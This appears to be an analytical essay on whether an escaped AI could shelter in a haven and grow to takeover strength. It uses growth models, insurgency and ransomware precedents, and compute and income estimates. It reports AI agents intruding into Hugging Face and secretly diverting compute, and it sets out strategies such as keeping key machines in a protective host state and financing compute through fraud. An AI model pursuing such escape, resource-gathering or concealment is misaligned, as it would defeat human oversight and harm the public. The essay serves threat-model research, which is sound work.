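If g is no greater than d, survival alone is never enough for takeover, even with perfect protection. An AI that doubles its strength every 12 months stays at one hundredth of the threshold for as long as it survives, and a slower one falls further behind each year. Takeover would require something else to happen, such as a collapse in the defences or a sudden gain in the AI's abilities.

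Assuming constant rates leaves out sudden jumps in capability, among other things. A sheltered AI might steal a much better model, or download a new open-weight one, and gain several years' worth of capability in a day. Part of its growth would then depend on progress at the frontier, so it might trail the most capable systems without falling steadily further behind. Its growth might also stop once it was using all the electricity its host could spare. The capability needed for takeover could drop if the defenders went to war with one another.

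The hazard is unlikely to stay constant either. It would probably rise as the AI became large enough to alarm other governments, and might fall once the host came to depend on the AI. A coup in the host country could raise it overnight. The formula also covers only one AI. If 20 AIs escaped without finding havens, each with a 3.6 per cent chance of reaching the threshold, and their fates were independent, the chance that at least one reached it would be about 52 per cent. The true figure would be lower, because defenders who learned to remove one AI would find the next easier to remove.

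Growth may also depend on the number of agents. Crawley and Tanaka study populations of misaligned agents that work together to gain computers and start more agents. In their model, a joint attempt succeeds with probability p, which rises with the size of the group. A success adds κ new agents for each existing one, while a fraction μ is lost to shutdowns, detection or lack of money. The population grows when κ × p is greater than μ. A group below a critical size therefore dies out, while a larger one grows, even though no individual agent has become more capable. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect and find it in animals that survive better in groups.

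In one of their examples, 16 agents succeed in 10 per cent of attempts but would need 20 per cent to replace their losses. The critical size is about 463 agents. By the same formula, a haven that halved the losses would lower it to 16, so a group that would shrink elsewhere could at least maintain its size. But if isolation also halved the number of agents gained from each success, the critical size would return to 463. Protection again helps only if it reduces losses by a larger proportion than it reduces growth.

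Crawley and Tanaka offer this as a toy model and do not claim that current agents are near such a point. They assume that the loss rate stays constant and that compute never becomes scarce, though they acknowledge that larger populations might face more detection. Both assumptions are doubtful for a haven, where machines are limited and growth attracts attention. Even a growing population would be far from able to take over. In their example, doubling the success rate takes 29 times as many agents, so adding agents would be a poor substitute for making them more skilled.

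### Placing the hard cases

The growth model treats strength as one number, but a rogue AI can be strong in one respect and weak in another. Gruetzemacher sorts adversarial cases by strategic capability, meaning how able the AI is, and systemic entrenchment, meaning how deeply it is embedded in critical infrastructure. This gives four types:

| | Little entrenched | Deeply entrenched |
|---|---|---|
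| **Less capable** | Nuisance rogue | ARA swarm |
| **Highly capable** | Self-exfiltration window | Entrenched rogue AI |

A nuisance rogue resists shutdown and can do real harm, but lacks the ability or access to be very hard to contain. The self-exfiltration window is the short period just after a highly capable AI becomes independent, when it still relies on machines that responders can identify. In autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA), an AI copies itself, pays its own running costs and adjusts to obstacles without human help. An ARA swarm consists of many modestly capable agents that do this, and they are hard to eradicate because they are spread across cloud servers and household devices. Gruetzemacher reserves "rogue AI" for the worst case, a sophisticated and deeply entrenched system that seeks power, may control money or physical assets, and has prepared for attempts to contain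 it.

The agents in the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face were capable but barely entrenched. Hyperdimensional remarks that, if all else had failed, somebody could have unplugged the computers that held their weights. The agents were near the self-exfiltration window but never entered it, because they did not become independent of OpenAI. The administrator access they gained inside OpenAI showed persistence and also increased their power, but OpenAI could take that power away.

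ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents* argues that the gap between such agents and ones that no single party can switch off is a matter of "procurement, not research", because everything an agent needs for sovereignty can be bought today. If so, a capable AI might not remain weakly entrenched for long. Buying it all would secure the agent's running costs and some spare copies. That would move it towards the right of Gruetzemacher's table, but not necessarily much closer to the takeover threshold.

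An ARA swarm is the clearest case of persistence without much power. It might survive for decades and still lack the skill to defeat a government. To threaten a takeover, it would have to become more capable, through better models or the kind of collaboration Crawley and Tanaka describe. The worry is that a haven would give such agents somewhere to improve without interruption.

An AI in a haven does not fit neatly into any of the four types, because the table does not account for government protection. A modest open-weight model with a tolerant host government has little capability and controls no critical infrastructure, so it resembles a nuisance rogue and might never become anything more. But outsiders cannot easily remove it, because the host's police and army protect it.

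A highly capable AI in the same position is more worrying. Its opponents might know which building it runs in, as they would during the self-exfiltration window, but be unable to act. A period that Gruetzemacher describes as narrow and urgent could then last for years, giving the AI time to spread copies, acquire assets and make itself useful to people abroad. Even a short stay might be enough for an AI already close to the threshold, while one that started far below it would need the haven to help it grow as well as keep it safe.

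## What makes a place a haven, and what havens have done for human groups

The reason nobody in a haven shuts an AI down largely determines how well the haven protects the AI and how much it helps the AI grow. The authorities may be unable or unwilling to do so, or they may want the AI for themselves. A private company may run the AI without its government knowing. Nobody has yet seen a rogue AI settle in a haven, so the closest evidence comes from rebels, terrorists and cybercriminals who have used havens.

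### Four kinds of haven

A state that is unable to act has lost control of some of its territory, or never had it. Its courts can order a shutdown, but its police cannot reach the building. This protects the AI from local law enforcement, but not from whichever armed group controls the area or from a foreign raid that the state is too weak to prevent. A haven like this supplies almost nothing, so somebody has to bring in the machines and a generator.

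A state that is unwilling to act has working police and courts but chooses not to use them against the AI. It may be a rival of the country that wants the AI stopped, or it may doubt the evidence. Its refusal protects the AI from foreign warrants and seizure orders, and usually from raids too, because sending forces into a functioning state risks a war. The state gives the AI nothing directly, but the AI, or people acting for it, can rent servers, use banks and hire staff there like anyone else.

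A sponsor can provide data centres, electricity, money and official cover, and its armed forces protect the site. But it also controls the power supply, so at first the AI depends more on the sponsor's goodwill than it would on anyone's in a lawless province, where it would get much less support.

A private operator can be careless or complicit. A careless cloud company does not check who its customers are or what its machines are doing, and it protects an AI only against discovery. OpenAI was in something like this position until it noticed what its agents had done to Hugging Face. A complicit company knowingly hosts the AI for money, as "bulletproof" hosting firms do when they ignore complaints about their criminal customers. Either may supply modern chips in a well-run building, which is better than most weak states could offer, but neither can resist a court order enforced by police for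 long unless its state is unwilling to act.

### Why the safest places are poorly equipped

*What to Do?* (2004), a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report, describes a map of possible terrorist havens that intelligence agencies had prepared. The map highlighted places with rugged terrain, weak government, a sparse population and room to hide or receive supplies, but with a town near enough for contact with the outside world. Apart from the nearby town, these are poor conditions for running a large AI. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, so a hundred such servers need roughly a megawatt before cooling. They also need spare parts, technicians and a fast connection.

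Al-Qaeda planned its attacks from a region where, according to the 9/11 Commission, electricity and telephones were scarce. Those shortages did not stop a group whose main assets were people and money, but they would stop most of what a large AI does. The Commission also remarks that strategists in the twentieth century focused on the great industrial heartlands, while those in the twenty-first focus on remote regions and failing states. The twentieth-century focus may be the better guide to where a rogue AI could grow. The most useful havens for it are countries with large power grids, good networks and a supply of imported chips.

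Governments of such countries can usually enforce their will on a data centre, because it is a large building with a known owner and noticeably high electricity use. An AI there is safe from outsiders only as long as the government wants it to be. An AI in a lawless region faces less threat from the government but has far fewer resources, and in the growth model this trade-off can leave it worse off.

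Well-equipped enclaves in badly governed places can avoid this trade-off for a while. South-East Asia's scam compounds did so until some lost their outside links, and a data haven on Sealand, an old sea fort off the English coast, tried to. A small open-weight model can avoid it more easily because it can run on one machine almost anywhere. So the shortage of electricity and hardware in ungoverned places limits an AI's power much more than its persistence.

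### What sanctuary did for insurgents

Insurgents need sanctuary, but they are more likely to win if a government provides it voluntarily, according to *How Insurgencies End* (2010), by Ben Connable and Martin Libicki of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Connable and Libicki examined 89 insurgencies that began between 1934 and 2004. Most came from an academic list of conflicts that had each killed at least 1,000 people and averaged at least 100 deaths a year. The study excluded 51 conflicts on that list, many of which were closer to coups or short uprisings.

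RAND analysts and research assistants then coded each case in two surveys in 2006. For sanctuary, they recorded whether insurgents could retreat to an adjoining country and whether that country let them in by choice. Sanctuary was "involuntary" if the country had no great wish to shelter the insurgents but little means of stopping them, which corresponds to a state that is unable to act. "Voluntary" sanctuary covered both countries that merely tolerated the insurgents and countries that actively helped them, so it combines the unwilling state and the sponsor. The outcomes were as follows, with the percentages worked out from RAND's counts:

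| Sanctuary | Insurgents won | Mixed outcome | Government won | Ongoing | Insurgents won, share of concluded cases | Government won, share of concluded cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 5 | 13 | 8 | 14% | 62% |
| Involuntary | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 30% | 30% |
| Voluntary | 20 | 10 | 12 | 4 | 48% | 29% |

Insurgents with either type of sanctuary lost outright about half as often as those with none. But only those with voluntary sanctuary won more often than the sample average of 36 per cent of concluded cases. A place that the authorities could not control seems to have helped insurgents avoid defeat, while victory was more common where a government chose to host them. This is close to the distinction between persistence and power, but there were only ten concluded cases of involuntary sanctuary. Insurgents won 30 per cent of those, compared with 48 per cent of cases with voluntary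 sanctuary, and RAND suggests as a rough rule that a difference of less than about 20 per cent could be chance.

The same study suggests that the host's help mattered more than its territory. About half of the insurgencies with involuntary sanctuary had little or no outside support. Insurgents in remote jungle or mountains lacked good supply routes, and their isolation could stunt the movement. RAND concludes that sanctuary may largely be a sign of broader state support. When RAND analyzed 11 factors together, state support for the insurgents was clearly associated with the outcome. Sanctuary had an association in the same direction, but it narrowly missed statistical significance. State support and sanctuary tend to occur together, so the analysis cannot cleanly separate their effects.

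Support also had to last. Leaving aside mixed and unfinished cases, insurgencies with a state sponsor won about twice as often as they lost. But RAND found that those whose sponsor withdrew completely lost about four times as often as they won. The Greek communists had bases, weapons and training from Yugoslavia until Marshal Tito closed the border in July 1949, and they had lost the war by the end of the year. Losing Yugoslavia's support was probably essential to their defeat, but they had also made the mistake of fighting as a conventional army against a force about ten times their size that had recently become much more competent.

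Some groups held a haven inside the country they were fighting, but holding out there did not guarantee victory. In 2002 the Sri Lankan government conceded a semi-autonomous zone to the Tamil Tigers, who kept a sizeable army there. The Tigers continued to attack, the government's forces reorganised, and by 2009 the Tigers' military wing was in ruins and their leader was dead. RAND also found that insurgencies that won had not, on average, lasted longer than those that lost.

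The Taliban are the best evidence that a haven can help a beaten movement win a whole country. After American and allied Afghan forces shattered their army in 2001, the survivors withdrew across the border to Quetta and Pakistan's tribal areas. By 2006 they had recovered enough to seize several districts of southern Afghanistan, and in 2021 they took Kabul. RAND had classed their war as one of 16 still ongoing, and its statistical model had suggested that governments would win 14 of these and reach a mixed outcome in the other two. The Taliban also had supporters on both sides of the border, income from drugs, and an opponent that depended on foreign troops who eventually left.

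Research on civil wars suggests that havens help rebels survive more than they help them win. In *Transnational Rebels*, the political scientist Idean Salehyan argues that rebels organise abroad to escape repression, because a state's power largely stops at its borders. He expects foreign bases to make a civil war more likely to begin and to continue. They also make peace harder to negotiate, because a government cannot easily check what rebels are doing in another country. The North Texan, his university's magazine, reports his finding that most rebel organisations since 1945 have operated from neighbouring countries. If many of those rebels lost, a base abroad was not enough for victory.

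### Did havens make these groups strong?

These figures don't prove that sanctuary caused the victories. A government may prefer to shelter rebels who already look likely to win, since it gains little from offending a neighbour to help a losing side. RAND accepts this, and warns that outside support does not necessarily rescue an insurgency that was not already on its way to victory.

Military strength was a poor guide to which insurgencies won. RAND reports that weak insurgencies won half of their decided cases, about the same share as in the whole sample. This counts against the simplest form of the objection, that strong groups attract hosts and then win because they are strong. A subtler form survives, which is that a shrewd host might have chosen its rebels by looking at the government they were fighting. Weak insurgents did best when their opponents were also weak or inept.

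Selection can also work in the opposite direction. Groups often flee abroad because they are losing at home, as the Taliban did in 2001. If havens attract desperate groups, the record of sheltered groups will make havens look less useful than they are.

A third distortion arises because, as RAND points out, its sample leaves out small insurgencies that died before they had killed enough people to qualify. If many of those died because they had nowhere to hide, the groups without sanctuary that did enter the sample were unusually hardy. The comparison would then understate how much a haven helps a group survive its first year. This gap is important for AI because an escaped AI would be easiest to remove just after its escape.

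An AI's host would have similar reasons to be selective. A government that could choose among several fugitive AIs might well take in the most capable one, and outsiders could later mistake the ability it already had for an effect of the haven.

### The argument over terrorist havens

The 9/11 Commission recommended that the United States find every actual or potential terrorist sanctuary and have a realistic plan for keeping terrorists there "insecure and on the run". It argued that the planners of a complex international attack need time and space to prepare, a command structure, and an opportunity to recruit, train and vet people. They also need a network for moving people and money, reliable communications, a chance to test the plan and, for some weapons, special materials. According to the Commission, Afghanistan gave al-Qaeda much of this. Veterans worked together there for years, screened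 recruits in isolated desert camps, and built supply networks that ran through Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates.

Paul Pillar, deputy chief of the CIA's counterterrorist centre in the late 1990s, disagreed in a September 2009 *Washington Post* column, later reprinted as *The changing reality of havens for terrorist groups* (Bangor Daily News, 2010). He pointed out that the most important preparations for the 2001 attacks took place in German apartments, Spanish hotel rooms and American flight schools. Very deadly attacks need few recruits, and terrorist groups had used the internet to become looser networks that no longer depended on a headquarters. Pillar accepted that a haven in Afghanistan would be of some use to terrorists, but asked whether preventing one would reduce the danger to the United States enough to justify the lives lost and money spent.

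The question mattered because the war in Afghanistan was then eight years old. Common Dreams' *'Safe Haven Myth' Bites the Dust* (2009) recommended the column, saying that fear of a haven had become the main fallback argument for a long campaign there. A month later, RealClearWorld's *Why Al Qaeda Wants a Safe Haven* (2009) replied to the sceptics that al-Qaeda had been much weaker since 2001 and needed an Afghan haven to rebuild its ability to attack the United States on a large scale.

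Much of this disagreement is about the size of the attacks. The Commission itself says that bombings such as those in Bali and Madrid, which killed hundreds of people, can be organised locally. Pillar's cases show that a few trained people can do the final work in rented rooms, but he says little about how al-Qaeda found and tested those people, which the camps did well. It seems that most attacks did not require a haven, though having one was valuable for the most ambitious attacks.

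The Commission's evidence also supports Pillar in one respect. It found that al-Qaeda exploited lax security in Western countries, especially Germany, and that the hijackers used the United States as a staging area, travelling under their real names with little fear of capture. These countries' governments were strong enough to stop the plot but were not looking for it. For a rogue AI, the equivalent would be a careless operator in a rich country, who would have better equipment than a hostile or failing state could provide.

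Neither side was discussing conquest. Al-Qaeda's haven helped it build up, over time, the ability to kill nearly 3,000 people in a day. But an American-led coalition responded to the attack by overthrowing the government that sheltered the group, and the group lost its haven.

### Ransomware gangs in Russia

Ransomware gangs resemble a rogue AI more closely than guerrillas do, since they work through networks and need little land. They break into an organisation's computers, lock or steal its files and demand payment. Some of the most successful gangs have worked from Russia, which does not extradite its citizens and has seldom prosecuted hackers whose victims are abroad. Several gangs have designed their software to check a computer's language settings and leave Russian-speaking users alone, which helps them avoid trouble with the Russian authorities. Russia is a haven where the state is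 unwilling to act, and it has good electricity and networks and plenty of skilled programmers.

The arrangement has been lucrative. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated in early 2025 that victims worldwide had paid ransomware gangs a record $1.25 billion in 2023 and about $814 million in 2024, though some of this went to gangs outside Russia. The damage can far exceed the ransom. In May 2021 a gang called DarkSide attacked Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half of the fuel used on the American East Coast, and the company closed its main line for several days. It paid a ransom of about $4.4 million, and American investigators later recovered most of the bitcoin.

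Opponents have still hurt the gangs from outside. In February 2024 police from several countries, led by Britain's National Crime Agency, seized servers and websites belonging to LockBit, then the most active gang. LockBit had a new site running within days, and the Russian whom prosecutors later named as its leader stayed out of reach, but the gang did not regain its former position. The haven protected the people much better than it protected their machines abroad or their reputation among other criminals. An AI, unlike the gang, would most need to protect its machines, so a prudent AI would keep the most important ones in the host country.

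The host's tolerance has also had limits, and Russia was evidently able to act against the gangs when it saw a reason to. In January 2022 its security service arrested members of another gang, REvil, and said it had acted at the request of the United States. The invasion of Ukraine a month later ended most cooperation of this kind.

After years of shelter, these gangs can shut down a hospital or a pipeline, but none of them governs anything. This is limited evidence against an AI takeover, because the gangs want money and have no obvious reason to seek power over a state. But it does show that a large criminal income from a well-equipped haven does not automatically lead to political power.

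### Where the comparison holds for AI

The most useful lesson from these cases is that a haven's safety depends on its host. A border would protect a server as it protects a camp, unless the pursuer crosses it by force, and the risk of doing that varies with the host. RAND judges that a raid on Syria or Iran large enough to deny sanctuary to al-Qaeda in Iraq would have escalated the Iraq war, whereas the United States did carry out strikes in Pakistan's tribal areas. An AI protected by a well-armed state would likewise be safer than one in a lawless province.

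The comparison is weaker for recruitment. Al-Qaeda spent years finding, training and testing its members, and its need to do so in private is one of the better arguments that it needed a haven. An AI does not need a training camp, because its copies start with its skills and probably its goals. For a single attack, or for a few copies doing small jobs, an AI may need a haven even less than the terrorists Pillar described.

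An AI operating on a large scale is more tied to a place than guerrillas are. Che Guevara, the Argentine revolutionary who fought in Cuba, wanted his fighters always on the move, and advised even those based in a friendly country to behave as if they were in a hostile camp. A few small copies of an AI could keep moving between rented machines, but ten thousand copies of a large model would need racks of chips that nobody can move overnight and enough electricity for outsiders to notice. Mao Zedong held that guerrillas could not last long or develop without base areas, and RAND judged that Guevara's more mobile method worked only in the mountains of Cuba. An AI trying to grow would probably need a base too, and its base would be easier to find than Mao's.

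An AI that lost its haven could start again elsewhere from stored weights, though without the machines, income and local allies it had built up in the haven. The Greek insurgents had no such backup when Yugoslavia closed its border.

The largest difference between an insurgency and an AI takeover is what counts as victory. Winning insurgencies took control of one country at most, and RAND also counted several groups as victorious because they had gained practical autonomy for a region. An AI takeover would have to succeed against every government that could resist. The 48 per cent success rate of insurgents with voluntary sanctuary therefore can't be used to estimate an AI's chances, though the gap between sheltered and unsheltered groups may still suggest whether a haven raises or lowers them.

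The host's strength relative to its enemies would also matter. A doctoral dissertation, *How Rebels' Goals Affect the Provision and Impact of Military Support*, separates rebels who want to seize the central government from those who want to secede. It finds that foreign help prolongs a war over the central government when the help is intensive and the sponsor is militarily stronger than the government under attack. Lighter help from a state of roughly equal strength can be enough to prolong a separatist war. An AI that only wanted to be left alone in its host's territory would be in a position like the separatists'. An AI that wanted to take over would be more like the rebels trying to seize the central government, but its opponents might include the strongest states in the world, and hardly any host would be stronger than such a coalition.

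## The computing power and money available in a haven

An AI in a haven needs chips to run on and money to pay for them. A host's army can keep foreign police away from a data centre, but it can't supply the chips. To gain strength faster than the people defending against it, as the argument for power requires, the AI also needs more chips and money every year.

### METR's early estimate

*The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (Joshua Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes, METR, November 2024) is the fullest early estimate of the money and compute rogue agents could gather on their own. In its scenario, agents earn money, buy compute with it, and run more copies of themselves. No government shelters them, so the estimate suggests what an AI might collect without a haven.

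The revenue calculation uses business email compromise, a common fraud in which criminals pose as a company's staff or suppliers. Clymer, Wijk and Barnes of METR estimated that agents with 5 per cent of this market would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Victims reported about $2.9 billion of losses to the FBI in 2023, and 5 per cent of that is $145 million. Their estimate holds only if worldwide losses are well above those reported to the FBI, which is plausible.

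METR's marker of large scale was 10,000 H100-equivalents, each with the same peak speed as one H100 chip. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, contains enough figures to estimate a rough price. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, while the compute it used grew from about 400,000 H100-equivalents to 1.7 million. Dividing the spending by the midpoint of that range gives about $15,000 a year per H100-equivalent, or $150 million for 10,000. Prices for chip time then rose by about 30 per cent in early 2026, bringing the total to nearly $200 million, and a smaller customer would probably pay more. The fraud income that METR imagined would therefore roughly cover the rent if the agents spent little on anything else.

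METR found no decisive barrier to reaching this scale. Agents have no legal identity, which makes it harder for them to buy chips, and the authorities would try to shut them down, but METR thought competent agents could probably overcome both difficulties. Its authors disagreed about whether agents only just able to replicate would get as far as 10,000 H100-equivalents. The doubt is reasonable, because an agent that barely covers its costs has little money left to expand. METR also gave the replication threshold lower priority in its own work, partly because the number of agents is a poor guide to the harm they can do, since a few agents with dangerous skills might cause a disaster while thousands without them might only commit a lot of fraud.

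Two years later, the agents' technical skill is much less in doubt, as the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face showed. A skilled agent could also come from an open-weight model rather than a laboratory's guarded servers. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* page for October 2026 puts the best open-weight model's cyber abilities only six to seven months behind those of the best closed models. Compute is more plentiful too. The world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025 to about 20 million H100-equivalents, so METR's 10,000 fell from about 0.15 per cent of the total to 0.05 per cent. But the price of using the new chips rose because companies have found profitable uses for them.

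### What 10,000 chips could do

Ten thousand H100s would fill a medium-sized data centre. If each eight-chip server draws 10 kilowatts, they need 12.5 megawatts before cooling, about as much as 10,000 American homes. Existing data centres have similar power capacity per chip. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts for its 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 11 megawatts per 10,000. Epoch AI estimates that New Carlisle, an Indiana site that Amazon built for Anthropic, has 1.1 gigawatts for about 700,000 H100-equivalents, or 16 megawatts per 10,000. New Carlisle cost about $35 billion, so a site for 10,000 H100-equivalents would cost about $500 million at the same rate.

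Ten thousand H100-equivalents is tiny compared with the biggest sites. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page ranks SpaceX's Colossus 2, in Tennessee, as the largest AI data centre. In May 2026 SpaceX was aiming to expand it to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI, and 10,000 would be less than 1 per cent of that.

How many copies these chips could run depends on how fast they produce tokens, the short pieces of text that a model generates. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI chips at the end of 2025 could have produced between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second from a model like Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model. The range is wide because each token takes more computation when the model is processing a longer text. That is 25 to 1,000 tokens a second for each of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents, or 250,000 to 10 million for 10,000 of them.

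01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a blog post, allows 100 tokens a second for each working agent. At that rate, 10,000 chips could run between 2,500 and 100,000 copies at once. Agents usually have to consider long records of their earlier work, so the true number is probably nearer the lower end. Even 2,500 is about twice the number of agents that used the message board in the Hugging Face incident. Because AI agents could work 168 hours a week, 2,500 copies would put in as many hours as 10,500 full-time workers.

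The same amount of compute also supports more agents over time. According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to late 2026, while its compute grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of compute could do nearly 1.8 times as much of this work. Some of this gain probably comes from newer chips, so a haven with old chips would get less of it. An AI that accepts being out of date hardly needs a data centre. Epoch AI found in 2025 that open models small enough to run on a single consumer chip matched the performance of frontier models within about a year.

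Training a better model from scratch takes far more compute than running an existing one. The largest training run Epoch AI has estimated, xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 calculations. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* defines an H100-equivalent as 1,979 trillion low-precision calculations a second at peak. If training achieved a third of that speed, 10,000 H100-equivalents would take about 2.4 years to match Grok 4's training run, and could not run any agents in the meantime.

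Developers also carry out many experiments before the final run, as Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* describes. If the final run took less than half of the compute, the whole project would occupy the 10,000 chips for nearly five years or longer. An AI that copied a published method could skip some of the experiments, but would be less likely to produce anything new.

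Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, reports that better methods halve the compute needed to train a model of a given ability about every eight months. After two years, training a model as good as Grok 4 would take an eighth as much compute, or between three and four months on 10,000 chips. By then, however, the AI could probably download an equally good open-weight model. It might do better to adapt that model to its own purposes, which usually takes a small fraction of the compute. Ten thousand chips would therefore give an AI a large workforce, but it could not match a frontier laboratory at training new models.

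### Where the chips are

About three-quarters of the world's AI compute is in the United States, where the authorities could shut a rogue AI down once they found it. This figure comes from Epoch AI, which compared the performance of large groups of AI chips in May 2025 and put China second with 15 per cent. It has aged, but Carnegie Endowment (2026) was still using it a year later. MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a bank's chart of estimates for 2025 and 2026, gives the same shares for the two countries. Applying the bank's percentages to 20 million H100-equivalents gives a rough idea of the quantities:

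| Location | Share of AI compute | Approximate H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 75% | 15 million |
| China | 15% | 3 million |
| European Union | under 5% | under 1 million |
| Everywhere else | 5% | 1 million |

Nobody seems to have published a separate figure for weakly governed places. The 5 per cent for "everywhere else" includes Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada, India and the Gulf states, so the share in weakly governed places is at most 5 per cent and probably a small fraction of that. If they held a hundredth of the 5 per cent, they would have about 10,000 H100-equivalents in all, spread over many countries and owners. Small sites are also the easiest to overlook. Epoch AI's database of data centres, which relies on satellite images and permits, covered only 86 sites in September 2026, with an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI compute.

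Ownership of AI compute is almost as concentrated as its location. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of it at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. All five are American companies with some data centres abroad, which gives the American government some influence over chips outside its territory. But a chip's owner does not necessarily know what a customer does with it. Epoch AI also estimates that the five best-equipped AI developers used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest went to many kinds of other users, any of whom might carelessly host a misaligned AI.

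China is the only place outside the United States with several million H100-equivalents. One Huawei data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. That is about 100,000 H100-equivalents, or ten times METR's marker, if Colossus 2 has reached its planned size. A rogue AI could run there for long only if Chinese officials failed to notice it or wanted to keep it.

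Smaller states can acquire large amounts of compute if they have money and a willing supplier. Egan describes a 2025 agreement under which the United Arab Emirates planned a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi and could import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. The United States was still working out the security conditions when she wrote, and nothing suggests that the Emirates would shelter a rogue AI. But the agreement shows that the distribution of AI compute among countries could change within a few years.

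Some buyers also get chips without permission. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with large-scale smuggling. The $3.2 billion difference would pay for about 64,000 H100-equivalents at New Carlisle's cost of $50,000 each. A determined government could therefore probably obtain 10,000 chips despite export controls.

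Almost all of these chips would still come from the same few companies. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page puts Huawei's output of AI compute in 2026 at less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, and according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly every leading AI chip. So a haven's opponents would have some influence over its supply of chips from the start.

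### What an AI could earn

At $200 million a year, 10,000 chips cost about $23,000 an hour. To cover that cost, each agent has to earn about $9 an hour if the chips run 2,500 agents, or about 23 cents an hour if they run 100,000. Many people who work at a computer charge much more than $9 an hour, so an agent that could do their jobs reliably would make a good profit as long as it had few rivals.

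Dean Ball, who writes Hyperdimensional, thinks some self-supporting agents will take jobs on freelance sites such as Upwork, and that competition will push their pay down to "subsistence". If thousands of agents can do the same job, they will undercut one another until the pay barely covers their running costs, since a small profit is better than none. An AI in this position could persist indefinitely, but it would have no money left to buy more chips, bribe an official or finance a campaign.

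A rogue AI selling its work would compete mostly with AI agents that work for people. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the data centres under construction could support more AI agents than the United States has workers, and asked whether there would be enough work for them. The companies behind these agents get bulk discounts on chips and can offer customers contracts, guarantees and legal recourse. A rogue AI can offer none of these openly, so it might have to charge less for the same work.

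An AI in a haven would have the advantage of no investors to repay, perhaps no taxes, and possibly cheap electricity from its host. An agent with rare skills could also earn well above its costs until others caught up. Ball is unsure how large the market for such agents will be. He can imagine working alone being so unprofitable that few of them exist, but he can also imagine them multiplying very quickly.

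Ball notes that crime sometimes pays better than lawful business. A participant in *The Agentic Clusterfuck*, an online discussion of rogue agents, says that lawful automated businesses will not use up the opportunities for scams and ransomware, so crime may stay profitable after lawful business no longer is. But criminals also compete with one another, and many will have their own AI. Another participant doubts that large numbers of agents running the best public models would earn enough to cover their high running costs.

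The sums are large even for organised crime. To rent 10,000 chips, an AI that relied on ransomware would need about a quarter of all ransomware payments made worldwide in 2024. That would make it one of the most wanted criminals in the world. Fraud is a bigger market, and an AI could combine several sources of income, but it would still attract the same attention.

So far there is little sign of such a crime wave. Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos surveyed American adults in June and September 2026 and detected no increase in the share who had experienced a cyber incident. Three months is a short period, though, and a survey of individuals would miss attacks on companies, which are usually more lucrative.

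An AI can also avoid paying rent by using other people's machines without permission. Fortune (2026) reported in March that a Chinese AI agent had secretly diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency, which means earning digital money by doing calculations for a blockchain. Compute taken this way is free until the owner notices. An AI that wanted thousands of chips for months could hardly rely on going unnoticed, which is one reason it might prefer a host that had agreed to provide them.

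### Holding digital money

An AI agent without identification can hold cryptocurrency more easily than it can open a bank account. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) is a review of how AI and cryptocurrency can be combined, written for the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts, a multi-university research group. They point out that anyone can create a cryptocurrency account and transfer funds without registration or identification, and that payments are irreversible. They consider this promising for payments by agents, since traditional finance assumes that a human owns each account. They also list unstoppable autonomous agents among the dangers of combining AI with decentralised systems, but say that research is needed to determine which dangers are realistic.

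Ari Juels, one of the review's editors, had already written about the risks. In *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, Marino and Juels (2025) argue that giving agents access to cryptocurrency and smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and can move money automatically, could create new kinds of harm. They want more technical research on preventing these harms so that agents can use digital money more safely.

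AI agents can still hold money much more easily than they can earn it. Coin Insider's *IC3 Says Crypto Cannot Solve AI Trust Alone* reports that IC3 researchers rejected claims that blockchains can make agents fully autonomous. The Defiant's *IC3 Paper Finds Most AI Agent Platforms Show No Evidence of Autonomous On-Chain Trading* covers a separate IC3 study of more than 1,900 projects that claimed to combine agents with cryptocurrency. Most platforms offered no clear evidence that their agents traded by themselves, although the tokens they had issued were worth more than $3 billion in total. Token holders lost $191.7 million overall, and the top 1 per cent took 81.4 per cent of the gains. A high price for an agent's token is therefore poor evidence that the agent can earn enough to support itself.

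Spending the money on compute may also be difficult. Allen and colleagues find that cryptocurrency has not become common in ordinary payments. They add that the builders of decentralised AI systems, which pool machines from many owners, have focused on showing that these systems can train large models and have not rigorously compared their costs with those of central data centres. If pooled machines turn out to be more expensive, an AI that relies on them will be at a disadvantage in a market where pay is already close to cost. A host government could help by giving the AI a registered company and a bank account, at least until other governments blocked its payments.

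### What a haven would add

An AI can earn money and rent machines over the internet from almost anywhere, so it does not need a haven to have an income. Suppose it keeps its weights, its records and the keys to its money on one server in a lawless province, and rents 10,000 chips from companies in the United States and Europe. The haven protects what is on the server, but the rented chips are as easy to shut off as they would be without it. If the cloud companies close its accounts, the AI loses all its rented computing power in a day. It can try again with the money it has left, but the haven has not given it any more money or computing power.

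In a state unwilling to act, the AI could keep its rented chips even if foreign governments complained. It would still have to pay the market price for them out of its earnings, most of which would probably come from customers or victims abroad.

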